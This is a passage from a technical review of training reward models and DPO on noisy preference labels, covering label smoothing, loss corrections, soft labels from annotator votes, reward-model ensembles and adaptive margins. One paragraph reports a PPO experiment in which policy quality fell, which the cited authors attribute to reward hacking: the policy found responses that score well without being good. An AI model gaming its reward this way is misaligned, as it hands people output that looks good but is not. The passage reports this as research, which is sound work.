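The unbiased loss, which has the strongest theoretical justification, did worse than the uncorrected loss except at higher assumed rates. All three methods did better when the assumed rate was well above the true noise level, and the corrections then generally reached the best accuracy. The usual theory gives no reason to overstate the noise, so some of the benefit probably comes from another effect, such as regularisation.

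They also measured calibration on CIFAR-100. At a rate of 0.1, the average difference between confidence and accuracy was 0.111 for the plain loss, 0.108 with smoothing, 0.153 with the error inside the likelihood and 0.214 with the unbiased loss. This counts against the last two, the corrections, because the main reason to use them in a reward model is to get reward gaps of the right size. In these networks, the corrections increased confidence in wrong labels as well as correct ones.

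Lukasik and colleagues found that smoothing made networks better teachers when labels were noisy, whereas Müller and colleagues had found that it made them worse teachers when labels were correct. On CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, the student of a smoothed teacher reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the student of an ordinary one. On CIFAR-100, smoothing the teacher improved its student by only half a point, while training the teacher with the likelihood correction improved its student by 2.7 points. These results are mildly encouraging for policy training, which also learns from another network's scores.

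*An Investigation of how Label Smoothing Affects Generalization* (2020) derives an optimal smoothing rate and tests it under several kinds of label noise. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes smoothing as having promising advantages over loss correction, but with little theory to explain them.

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To Smooth or Not?*, argue that the advantage disappears when noise is high. Suppose that ε* is the best smoothing rate for correct labels. With two classes and a flip rate of ρ, they show that the best rate becomes

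(ε* − ρ) / (1−2ρ).

Random flips at rate ρ already smooth the labels by ρ, so the loss should supply only the remaining smoothing, which is negative when ρ exceeds ε*, the best smoothing rate for correct labels. If ε* is 0.1, the remaining smoothing is 0.056 at a flip rate of 0.05, zero at 0.1 and −0.167 at 0.2. If correct labels need no smoothing, the formula gives the unbiased loss.

Wei and colleagues also prove that, when both classes have the same flip rate, each of the two corrections is equivalent to negative smoothing in the sense that the same predictions minimise the average loss. Training can still proceed differently, as the ninefold difference in update strength shows.

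Their experiments support the pattern, with exceptions. On Splice, a small public dataset, accuracy without flips was 98.0% at their highest positive smoothing rate, 97.6% with the plain loss and 94.3% at their most negative rate. After they flipped 40% of the labels, the order reversed, and the same three settings scored 76.0%, 80.6% and 84.5%. On CIFAR-10 with 20% noise, strong positive and strong negative smoothing both reached 88.9%, against 85.1% for the plain loss. With 60% noise, every positive rate they tried did worse than the plain loss, and the most negative rate did best. But on CIFAR-100 with 60% noise, positive smoothing still raised accuracy from 38.1% to as much as 41.6%, while negative smoothing reached 46.5%.

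Negative smoothing often settled in a poor solution on the CIFAR sets, so Wei and colleagues also tried starting from a network first trained on the ordinary loss, and they reported the better of the two results for each rate. Their explanation for why this helps is that networks learn the clean examples first, so making them more confident later mostly strengthens what they have learned correctly. The sign of the smoothing rate still mattered less than the choice of method. On CIFAR-10 with 60% noise, early-learning regularisation, which holds a network close to its own early predictions, reached 88.9%, compared with 77.8% for negative smoothing.

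The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Lukasik and colleagues used moderate noise and long training, which favour regularisation. The number of classes also matters. With 60% noise spread over CIFAR-10's nine wrong classes, the right class is still six times as common as any other. A preference label with a 40% flip rate is right only one and a half times as often as it is wrong. Smoothing therefore stops helping at a lower noise rate on preference data, unless overfitting is the larger problem.

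### Conservative and robust DPO

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO, which is DPO with label smoothing, in a 2023 note on noisy preferences. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows how it relates to the likelihood correction, which puts the error rate inside the likelihood. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the conservative DPO loss is an upper bound on the corrected loss at the same error rate. The bound is loose for the labels most likely to be wrong. At ρ = 0.1 and an implicit reward gap of −4, the conservative DPO loss is 3.62 and the corrected loss is 2.17.

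Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, robust DPO, applies the unbiased loss to DPO's implicit reward. They acknowledge that a flipped label then produces a larger gradient in the wrong direction than under plain or conservative DPO, but they argue that correct labels also produce larger gradients and outnumber the flipped ones.

Robust DPO has a proven bound on the effect of the noise for a simplified policy, in which a response's score is a linear function of fixed features. If the starting model's responses cover those features well enough, robust DPO needs about 1/(1−2ρ)² times as many pairs as plain DPO needs with correct labels, which is 1.6 times as many at ρ = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4. Much of this increase comes from the flips themselves, whatever the loss. When two responses are close, flips shrink the better one's expected lead by a factor of 1−2ρ, so even a simple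 majority count needs about 1/(1−2ρ)² times as many votes to identify the better response. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, also describe how generalisation worsens as the noise rate rises. They study DPO and related losses after a limited number of training steps, which is closer to practice than assuming full convergence.

The main experiment in *Provably Robust DPO* trained ordinary reward models as well as DPO policies. The task was to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone, using GPT-2 large, a small language model. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Chowdhury and colleagues kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1, took 10,000 of them for training and flipped 40% of the labels. They then either ran DPO directly on this data or trained a reward model on it and used that model for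 PPO.

| Loss and labels | DPO, mean true reward | Reward model and PPO, mean true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Plain, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Smoothing, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unbiased, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The unbiased loss recovered nearly all of the lost reward in both cases. Smoothing helped the reward model but not DPO, although the DPO comparison depends on when training stops. At step 400, plain DPO had dropped to 0.72, while conservative DPO was at 0.82. If the smoothing rate was also 0.4, it is surprising that smoothing helped at all, because the loss would then be minimized at a reward gap of only 0.08, even for a response that annotators always prefer.

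These conditions suit the unbiased loss very well. The flips were uniform, and Chowdhury and colleagues knew the flip rate and had removed the near-ties. Training lasted 1,000 steps of 16 pairs, or 1.6 passes over the data, which left little time for the model to memorise labels and make the loss diverge.

Their second experiment used the HH-RLHF pairs without added noise, so the flip rate was unknown. They tried four rates for robust DPO and chose 0.1, then used the same rate for conservative DPO without tuning it separately. A judge model compared each policy's responses with the dataset's chosen responses, and the table gives the policy's improvement in win rate over the starting model.

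| Method | GPT-2 large | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| Conservative DPO | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| Robust DPO | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Conservative DPO did not consistently underperform in later tests. In the DPO experiments of *When Human Preferences Flip*, it was slightly better than plain DPO on most scores. Its effect seems to be small and to depend on the setting.

Both methods are available in TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library, where they are easy to confuse. According to the *TRL documentation*, both take the assumed flip rate through the option "label_smoothing", and a separate option selects the robust loss. With "label_smoothing" at 0.1, the conservative loss subtracts 0.1 from the plain update strength of every pair, while the robust loss adds 0.125.

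### The cost of a wrong guess

Suppose the true flip rate is ρ but a developer assumes ρ′. Both corrections then aim for the gap at which

σ(Δ) = [(1−2ρ)p + ρ − ρ′] / (1−2ρ′).

If the right-hand side reaches 1, no finite gap is large enough. The table shows where the gaps settle when the true flip rate is 0.1.

| True gap | Assumed rate 0 (plain loss) | Assumed rate 0.05 | Assumed rate 0.1 | Assumed rate 0.2 |
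|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 1 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.65 | 2 | No limit |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2.56 | 4 | No limit |

Guessing too low a rate of wrong labels leaves some of the shrinkage in place, but is never worse than using the plain loss. Guessing too high can make the gaps of all the clearer pairs grow without limit. The likelihood correction slows this growth because its updates fade as a gap grows. The updates from the unbiased loss don't fade to zero. For the pair with a true gap of 4 and an assumed rate of 0.2, their average strength never falls below 0.14.

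On Waveform, another small dataset, Wei and colleagues measured very negative losses when the correction assumed too many wrong labels. With 10% of the labels flipped, the smoothing rate that corrects for 10% gave an average loss of 0.198, close to the 0.180 they measured with correct labels and no smoothing. The rate that corrects for 30% gave an average loss of −61,893. Even the correction for 10% gave an average loss of −36.8 when none of the labels were wrong.

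Overestimating the flip rate is a real risk with human preference data, because the 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's annotators is compatible with a flip rate of 16% or with almost no flips. If a developer assumed 16% and the true rate were zero, every pair with a true gap above 1.66 would have no finite best gap. Christiano and colleagues' 5% is a much safer assumption, since even with no flips it causes this problem only for true gaps above 2.94.

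Developers can also choose the assumed rate by accuracy on held-out pairs, as Chowdhury and colleagues did. Natarajan and colleagues likewise tuned their noise rates by cross-validation. If the held-out labels are flipped uniformly at rate ρ, a true accuracy of a becomes (1−2ρ)a + ρ. At ρ = 0.1, a reward model that is right 80% of the time scores 74%, and a better model still tends to score higher. But accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, and the loss targets the same order at every assumed rate below 0.5. Accuracy is therefore little help in judging whether the gaps between scores are the right size. The rate with the best accuracy also isn't an estimate of the flip rate, since Lukasik and colleagues got their best accuracy from rates far above the true one.

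No choice of ρ can help if the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of pairs. *RE-PO*, a recent method for noisy preference data, does not assume a known rate. It infers the probability that each label is correct and weights the pairs accordingly.

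## Soft labels from votes and graded judgements

A single assumed flip rate applies equally to pairs on which all annotators agreed and pairs on which they split. Some datasets record several votes on each pair, or let annotators answer "slightly better" as well as "better". Developers can use this information to give each pair its own soft label, a probability q that the recorded winner is the better response.

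### From votes to a target

If k of n annotators prefer response A to response B, the simplest soft label is the share q = k/n. A vote for a tie can count as half a vote for each side. With q in place of 1, the loss becomes

ℓ_q(Δ) = −q log σ(Δ) − (1−q) log σ(−Δ) = −log σ(Δ) + (1−q)Δ,

and the update strength is q − σ(Δ). This is label smoothing with ε = 1−q, except that ε now comes from the votes on that pair. It is also the average of the plain loss over the n separate votes, so it assumes nothing that the Bradley-Terry model does not already assume.

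Suppose three annotators prefer A and one prefers B. The soft label is 0.75, and the loss is lowest at a reward gap of log(0.75/0.25) = log 3, or about 1.10. A majority vote would turn the same four judgements into a hard label for A, and the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. At a gap of 4, the hard label still gives a gradient of size 0.018 that widens the gap, while the soft label gives a gradient of size 0.232 that narrows it.

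| Votes for A and B | Best gap, majority label | Best gap, majority label smoothed at ε = 0.1 | Best gap, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | No limit | 2.20 | No limit |
| 3 to 1 | No limit | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 2 to 2 | No majority | No majority | 0 |

A fixed smoothing rate treats the pairs in the top two rows the same. At ε = 0.1, the split pair's gap may grow to twice its proper size. At ε = 0.25, the split pair's gap is correct, but the unanimous pair's gap also stops at 1.10.

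The majority label is closer to the truth than the soft label when annotators disagree because of careless mistakes, but further from it when people are closely split. If everyone prefers A but each annotator misclicks 10% of the time, the soft labels average 0.9 and hold the reward gap near 2.20, whereas a majority of five votes picks the wrong response on only 0.9% of such pairs. If 60% of people really do prefer A, a majority of five votes picks B 32% of the time, and the hard label then gives B a probability of 1.

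A developer who knows the flip rate ρ can correct the share q by using (q − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) as the target. At ρ = 0.1, this turns a share of 0.9 back into 1. It also turns a unanimous vote (q = 1) into 1.125, which is the same target as in the unbiased loss and causes the same instability.

### Graded answers

One annotator can also supply a soft label by giving a graded answer. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, work out when this is legitimate. They let the label take values from any fixed set of levels from 0 to 1. A clear preference for A is 1, a tie is 0.5, and "slightly better" might be 0.75, meaning that three in four people would prefer A. The loss is ℓ_q, with q equal to the label.

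Liu and colleagues' central assumption is that the labels are right on average, meaning that if a share p of people prefer A to B, the expected label for that pair is p. Ordinary binary labels meet this condition under the Bradley-Terry model, because a label that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has mean p. For graded answers, they appeal to the "wisdom of the crowd", the idea that individual judgements can be wrong while their average is accurate.

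Under this assumption, finer levels do not change the average target but reduce its random variation. For a pair with p = 0.6, a binary label has a variance of 0.24. With levels 0, 0.5 and 1, annotators could answer 0.5 80% of the time and 1 otherwise, which gives the same mean and a variance of 0.04. Adding levels at 0.2 and 0.8 can reduce the variance to 0.02, so most of the reduction in this example comes from allowing ties.

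Liu and colleagues formalize the same intuition by proving that finer feedback lowers Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a family of models can fit random noise on a given sample. When this complexity is low, the training loss is a more reliable guide to the loss on new data. They suggest the result may also be relevant to knowledge distillation, in which a student network trains on a teacher's probabilities.

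Liu and colleagues compared five-level, three-level and binary labels, with slight preferences set at 0.2 and 0.8. Finer labels gave better reward models, both on held-out data of the same kind and on different data. Including a certain proportion of tied pairs also helped. A tied pair has a target of 0.5, so it pulls the reward gap toward zero from either side, with a strength of 0.38 when the gap is 2. The plain loss can't use a tied pair unless someone picks a winner arbitrarily.

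A strong reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels in these experiments, so the results support the statistical argument but don't show whether human annotators use "slightly better" in the way the assumption requires. If annotators say "slightly better" about pairs on which 90% of people would agree, a target of 0.75 halves the reward gap from the correct 2.20 to 1.10.

One reason to expect such errors is that preference strength and the share of people who agree are different quantities. If two responses are identical except for one spelling mistake, nearly everyone will prefer the correct one but call it only slightly better. The pair's target would be close to 1 if based on votes, but 0.75 if based on graded answers. Liu and colleagues note that their framework can guide the instructions given to annotators. These instructions could define each answer by the share of other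 people expected to agree, instead of by how large the difference feels.

### Soft labels against majority labels

Results from ordinary classification mostly favour soft labels. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, trained small classifiers on frozen embeddings, with either the full distribution of votes or the majority class as the label. On a language-inference dataset with 100 votes per item, soft labels raised accuracy from 51.8% to 55.3%. On a politeness dataset with 6.7 votes per item and a set of ambiguous photographs with about 50 votes each, the two kinds of label gave the same accuracy within the spread of ten runs.

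Soft labels also brought the predictions closer to the annotators' votes on all three datasets. In Singh and colleagues' results, KL divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions, fell by 32% for the photographs, 13% for language inference and 16% for politeness. The average reduction is therefore about 20%, although they report it as 32%. With majority labels, the validation loss began to rise earlier in training than with soft labels, a sign of overfitting.

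The results for reward models are less clear. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, compared soft and majority labels in Bradley-Terry models built on Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They used four datasets with split votes: MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, which people labelled, and PersonalLLM, whose ten "annotators" are reward models. They counted a tie as half a vote for each side, dropped pairs whose votes split evenly, and ignored preference strength, so "slightly better" and "clearly better" each counted as one vote.

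They tested the models on RewardBench and on PPE-P, a test of agreement with human preferences. The table shows accuracy.

| Training data | Model size | RewardBench, soft | RewardBench, majority | PPE-P, soft | PPE-P, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 55.6% | 56.2% |
| MultiPref | 3B | 71.7% | 75.9% | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 60.4% | 59.9% |
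| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 57.3% | 57.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 60.4% | 60.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 59.0% | 59.0% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% | 77.7% | 60.9% | 60.3% |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 58.5% |

On RewardBench, models trained on MultiPref with majority labels score 4 points higher than those trained with soft labels at 3 billion parameters, but nearly 4 points lower at 8 billion. Each result is a single figure with no spread given across training runs, so some of these reversals may be due to chance. On PPE-P, the two kinds of label never differ by more than about 2 points.

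MultiPref may be hard for small models because its votes are evenly split. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prepared the data slightly differently and found that the majority side had 63% of the votes on average, compared with 74% on HelpSteer2. At the start of training, when the reward gap is near zero, a pair judged 3 to 1 has an update strength of 0.25 with a soft label and 0.5 with a majority label. With only about 8,000 pairs and two passes over them, the soft-label models may have learned less. The smallest one scored below chance on RewardBench, so that row is weak evidence about which target is better for a model that has learned the task.

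Soft labels have a more consistent advantage in calibration. Fang and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded outcome. Lower is better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25. On PPE-P, soft labels gave the lower score in seven of the eight comparisons above, though one of the seven was practically a tie. The exception was HelpSteer2 at 8 billion parameters, where majority labels scored 0.235 and soft labels 0.248. The majority-label models scored above 0.25 in six of the eight comparisons, so their probabilities were less useful than a constant 50%, even though they picked the preferred response more often than not. The soft-label models scored above 0.25 in three.

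The soft-label models also had smaller reward gaps, as the formula predicts, and this difference may matter for policy training. Fang and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter models trained on MultiPref to score responses from a 1-billion-parameter policy, and judged the results with UltraRM-13b, a larger reward model that stood in for true quality. When they sampled up to 64 responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, soft and majority labels did about equally well. When they trained the policy with PPO, quality under the majority-label model soon fell, even though that model had the higher RewardBench accuracy. They attribute the fall to reward hacking, in which the policy finds responses that score well without being good.

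A difference in score scale could explain much of this. Picking the best of 64 responses depends only on their order. PPO maximises the score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving the penalty. Fang and colleagues list one penalty coefficient, 0.02, for their PPO runs, and the majority-label model's larger gaps would have weakened that penalty. A third reward model, which learned a variance for each response and had no fixed scale, also degraded, although it apparently trained on soft labels too. Separating the effects would require repeating the PPO runs with all scores rescaled to the same spread, or with a penalty tuned for each model.

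Fang and colleagues' proposed method did better than both. It learns a variance and adds coarse quality labels for single responses, taken from a strong reward model or an AI judge. With the reward model's labels, a 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 82.1% on RewardBench and stayed stable in PPO. The reward model that supplied the labels scores 93.1% on RewardBench when its scores are converted into the same kind of labels, so a good part of the gain probably comes from the extra supervision.

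### When there are only a few votes

Most datasets with several votes per pair have only three to ten, so the share of votes for response A is a poor estimate of the share of people who prefer it. If 75% of people prefer A, four random annotators will split 3 to 1 for A only 42% of the time. They will be unanimous for A 32% of the time, evenly split 21% of the time, and mostly or entirely for B 5% of the time. The standard error of the vote share is 22 percentage points.

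A unanimous vote is the most misleading case, because its soft label is the same as a hard label. Four annotators will all choose A about half the time even when only 84% of people prefer it, a share that corresponds to a best reward gap of 1.66. A standard remedy is to add one imaginary vote for each side. A 4–0 vote then counts as 5–1, with a best gap of 1.61, and a 3–1 vote counts as 4–2, with a best gap of 0.69. This is a form of label smoothing that weakens as the number of real votes grows. It will be too weak if the true shares in a dataset are mostly near one half, and too strong if they are mostly near 0 or 1.

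The errors in the vote shares cancel on average. Halpern and colleagues prove that, under squared error, having n votes per pair adds the average of p(1−p)/n to the expected loss. This amount is the same for every model, so it doesn't change which model is best given enough pairs. The sampling error doesn't change the best model under the soft-label loss either, because that loss is linear in q. But a network that fits each pair's votes too closely will still learn the sampling error along with the preference.

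Showing the network one vote at a time might prevent this. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested the idea on images, not preference pairs, using CIFAR-10H, which adds human votes to 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. One method cycles through an image's recorded votes, using one as a hard label on each pass. Another draws a label at random from the vote shares at the start of each pass. Random drawing gives the same expected loss as soft labels and only adds noise to the updates. For a preference pair, the variance of that noise would be q(1−q) per update, so it would be largest on evenly split pairs and zero on unanimous ones.

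To imitate sparse data, they drew 5 to 50 votes per image and measured each network's loss against the full human distribution.

| Votes per image | Soft labels | Random drawing | Cycling through votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 | 0.565 |
| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 | 0.537 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 | 0.524 |

Hard labels that changed from pass to pass did better at every setting, and their advantage tended to be larger on images whose sampled votes were further from the full distribution. This evidence is only suggestive, because each figure averages five runs, too few for any single comparison to remain significant after correction for the number of tests. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which may reflect variation between runs.

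With the full vote distributions, random drawing and soft labels had similar losses, at 0.505 and 0.510. Both did far better than fixed label smoothing, at 0.626, and majority labels, at 0.728. Changing the randomly drawn labels during training was essential. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept each one for 50 passes, the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669.

These networks made 200 passes over 8,000 images, whereas reward models usually make one pass over their data. In a single pass, cycling would use only one vote per pair, and on a pair judged 3 to 1, that would be the minority vote a quarter of the time. A soft label uses all four votes at once without adding noise, so it is better for short training. Cycling would be worth testing on small preference datasets that need many passes.

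The other objection is cost. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that data with several annotators per item are scarce and usually more expensive. Most pairs in OpenAI's summary comparisons have one annotator, so Halpern and colleagues could use only the 3,217 pairs with at least two. Labelling one pair four times takes as much labour as labelling four pairs once, and a network can average out the noise in single votes across similar pairs. Repeated votes are most useful where developers need to know how much people disagree about a particular pair.

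### Close pairs and divisive pairs

Even with unlimited votes, a single score per response can't capture the difference between a pair that annotators find about equally good and a pair that splits them into two firm camps. Both pairs have a soft label of 0.5 and a best score gap of zero, so the reward doesn't favour either response. This is harmless when the responses are interchangeable, but when annotators are firmly split, each response will strongly displease half the users.

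Halpern and colleagues object to the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that annotators are interchangeable and their votes are noisy measurements of one true reward. They instead aim to reproduce the vote shares with several reward models. They call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers A and B, the weighted share of reward models that score A higher equals the share of annotators who prefer A. If annotators prefer A by 3 to 1, for example, three of four equally weighted models should score A higher. Each reward model can then be used to train its own policy. A system could show users answers from several policies, let them choose a policy, or pick one at random in proportion to its weight.

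In principle, a small ensemble of reward models is enough to approximate the annotators' vote shares. If k annotators are picked at random and one reward model is built to match each, the share of models that prefer A has an expected squared error of p(1−p)/k, where p is the share of all annotators who prefer A. This error is at most 1/(4k). At least one choice of k annotators must do as well as the average, so 25 reward models can keep the mean squared error within 0.01, which is a typical error of 10 percentage points. This proves that such an ensemble exists, but finding one is a separate problem. Halpern and colleagues also prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally intractable in general (unless P = NP), even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

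In practice they add reward models one at a time, training the first to match the vote shares and each later one to match the remaining error. They readjust the weights after every addition. They trained ensembles of eight 8-billion-parameter models on MultiPref, PersonalLLM, HelpSteer2 and the summary comparisons. Two to four models were enough to beat the best possible result for a single model that always predicts the majority preference, and the gains tapered off at around six.

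That baseline is easy to beat on split votes. A model that always picks the majority's choice counts as predicting 100%, so its squared error is 0.0625 on every pair judged 3 to 1. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model with soft labels predicts σ(Δ), which is about 75% at a gap of 1.10, so its error on the same pair is almost zero. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an ensemble matches vote shares better than one reward model with soft labels would. The ensemble's advantage is that its members can disagree and so lead to different policies. Halpern and colleagues found that the members ranked new responses differently, but in the paper's examples the top-ranked responses differ mostly in tone and emphasis. For a question about whether the Bible is based on facts, all five of the models shown favoured cautious, neutral answers.

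The members also may not correspond to real groups of people, because different populations can produce the same pairwise vote shares. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, and B is nobody's favourite. If the two rankings were instead B, A, C and C, A, B, every pair would still split evenly, but A would be nobody's favourite.

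Pairwise calibration also does not distinguish close pairs from divisive ones. It counts only which response each reward model scores higher, and Halpern and colleagues assume that every annotator has a definite preference on every pair. If annotators are indifferent and vote at random, half the models in a calibrated ensemble will favor each response, just as they would if the annotators were evenly and strongly divided. Other methods, such as the one in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, replace each response's single score with a distribution, but a two-to-two vote is the same data whether the annotators were indifferent or divided.

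Graded answers from several people can distinguish close pairs from divisive ones. Four answers of "about the same" indicate a close pair, while two of "A is clearly better" and two of "B is clearly better" indicate a divisive one. Averaging the grades gives a target of 0.5 in both cases, so a developer who wants to treat the two kinds of pair differently has to keep the individual answers.

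## Margins inside the loss

Soft labels use the strength of a preference to change the target probability. A margin uses it to demand a larger reward gap. With a margin m, the loss on a preference pair is

ℓ_m(Δ) = −log σ(Δ − m),

and the update strength is σ(m − Δ). A pair with a margin of 1 and a gap of 3 has the same loss and gradient as an ordinary pair with a gap of 2.

| Reward gap Δ | Update strength, plain loss | Update strength, m = 1 | Update strength, m = 3 |
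|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.953 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.047 | 0.269 |

A positive margin raises the update strength at every gap, so it never weakens the update from a wrong label. On a disputed pair with a gap of −4, the plain update is already close to its maximum of 1, and a margin of 1 adds only 0.011. Most of the increase goes to pairs that the model scores nearly equally or already ranks as the label does.

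Any protection against noise is therefore relative to the pull of correct labels. At a correctly learned gap of 4, one reversed label offsets about 55 correct labels under the plain loss, but only about 21 with a margin of 1 on every pair. The same margin also speeds up memorisation. Once the network has fitted a wrong label to a gap of 4, the gradient widening that gap is 2.6 times as large as under the plain loss.

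An adaptive margin can do more, provided that doubtful pairs get smaller margins than clear ones. At a reward gap of 2, the loss gradient for a clear pair with a margin of 3 is about six times as large as for a doubtful pair with no margin. At a gap of −4, the two gradients are almost equal, so even well-chosen margins do little to reduce the influence of labels that the model strongly contradicts.

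Margins also widen the fitted reward gaps. If 75% of annotators prefer A to B, the plain loss is minimized at a gap of 1.10. With a margin of 1 on every label, it is minimized at 1.78, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 86%. This widening counteracts the shrinkage that random label flips cause, but unevenly. At a flip rate of 0.1, a margin of 1 turns true gaps of 1, 2 and 4 into 1.33, 2.19 and 2.93, which overcorrects the first two and undercorrects the third.

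### Margins from people's ratings

Meta used rating-based margins for Llama 2, its 2023 family of language models. Its annotators chose the better response and rated how much better it was. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists one set of margins that Meta tried: 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better". At a gap of zero, these margins give update strengths of 0.953, 0.881, 0.731 and 0.5.

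Meta compared reward models trained with and without the margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the margin can make the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses are easier to tell apart, which are also the pairs with the largest margins. Later researchers used the same kind of preference-strength rating in other ways. NVIDIA, for example, got better results by multiplying the loss by the rating, which the developers of the INF-ORM reward model also call a margin.

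Ratings help with only some kinds of noise. If two responses are nearly equal, an annotator will probably choose "slightly better" or "negligibly better", so a label that could have gone either way gets a small margin. But an annotator who misreads an obvious pair, or clicks on the wrong side of the scale, may mark the worse response as "significantly better", which gives the wrong label the largest margin.

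Ratings also take extra work to collect, and most public preference datasets don't have them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues took margins from the average gap across an ensemble of reward models. Three methods from 2025 get margins from the reward model itself or by asking annotators a simpler question.

### Margins from the model's text predictions

A reward model usually starts as a language model, so it can also estimate how likely it would have been to write each response. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, use this estimate for what they call the Act-Adaptive Margin. They keep the network's text-generating layer alongside its scoring layer and set

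M = L(rejected) − L(chosen),

where L is the usual training loss for text prediction, the negative log-probability of the response summed over its tokens. If the network finds the chosen response more likely than the rejected one, M is positive. Fang, Lin and colleagues treat a large M as a sign that the network is confident in the label.

The Act-Adaptive Margin, M, is negative when the network assigns the rejected response a higher likelihood than the chosen one, and a negative margin reduces the label's effect on training. At a reward gap of zero, the update strength is 0.881 with M = 2 and 0.119 with M = −2. At a gap of −4, it is 0.982 without a margin and 0.881 with M = −2. The Act-Adaptive Margin is therefore better suited to noisy labels than a margin that is always positive, as long as likelihood is a reasonable guide to quality.

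Likelihood can be a poor guide for setting margins, partly because longer responses have more tokens and so usually a higher summed loss. At an average loss of 1 per token, 50 extra tokens in the rejected response add about 50 to the margin, which makes the update strength practically 1 whatever the scores are. Averaging the loss over tokens would remove most of this effect. A related weakness is that the derivation, which starts from a difference between two KL divergences, drops two entropy terms because training doesn't change them. Those terms differ from pair to pair, so dropping them changes which pairs get the larger margins.

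Fang, Lin and colleagues developed the method for role-playing chatbots. They trained one reward model on 4,873 expert-labelled pairs comparing how well replies fit what the character should know, and another on 4,600 pairs comparing how engaging the character is. Both started from Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often the models agreed with people on new pairs, averaged over characters in the training data and characters outside it.

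| Training | Knowledge | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Margin | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Margin and text-prediction loss | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Both, plus extra pairs selected by the model | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The headline gain of 13 points comes from the bottom row, in which the reward model also selected unlabelled pairs for its own training set. The margin alone adds 8.5 and 6.4 points. A small text-prediction loss, which preserves the network's ability to write, adds another 4 to 5 points. No run combines it with the plain loss, so it might have helped without any margin. The baseline is also weak, since the plain reward models agreed with people only 50.8% and 52.0% of the time on unfamiliar characters.

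The gains were smaller on general data. Fang, Lin and colleagues trained on Skywork's public preference dataset of about 80,000 pairs and compared the Act-Adaptive Margin with the plain loss and with margins that GPT-4o assigned. On RewardBench, the plain loss scored 87.4%, GPT-4o's margins 88.2% and the Act-Adaptive Margin 90.5%, with most of the improvement in reasoning. On JudgeBench, a harder test of correctness, the scores were 66.8%, 66.2% and 68.1% respectively. Despite the small overall gain on JudgeBench, the mathematics score fell from 85.7% to 75.0%.

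They also used the role-play reward models to choose training pairs for DPO. On a Chinese role-play benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter policy scored 3.25 before DPO, 3.26 after DPO on pairs chosen using the plain reward model, and 3.58 after DPO on pairs chosen using the margin-trained model. They give sensitivity to noisy labels as one reason for changing the plain loss, but they did not add wrong labels in any of these experiments.

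### Larger margins for harder pairs

Li, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *APLOT*, do the opposite and assign larger margins to pairs that are hard for the model. They argue that the plain loss overfits easy pairs and separates similar responses too little.

For each training batch of B pairs, they compare every chosen response i with every rejected response j, including responses to other prompts, and calculate a cost

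C_ij = 0.5 S_ij + 0.5 [1 − σ(r_i − r_j)].

S_ij is the similarity of the network's internal representations of the two responses, and r_i and r_j are their scores. The cost C_ij is high when the responses are similar or the chosen one doesn't score clearly higher. Optimal transport finds weights T_ij that match the chosen responses to the rejected ones at the lowest total cost, with an extra term that spreads the weights out. The margin for pair i is the weighted sum of its costs, Σ_j T_ij C_ij.

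Consider what would happen if each pair's margin were simply its own cost:

- A near-tie with similarity 0.9 and a gap of 0 would have a margin of 0.70, which raises its update strength from 0.5 to 0.67.
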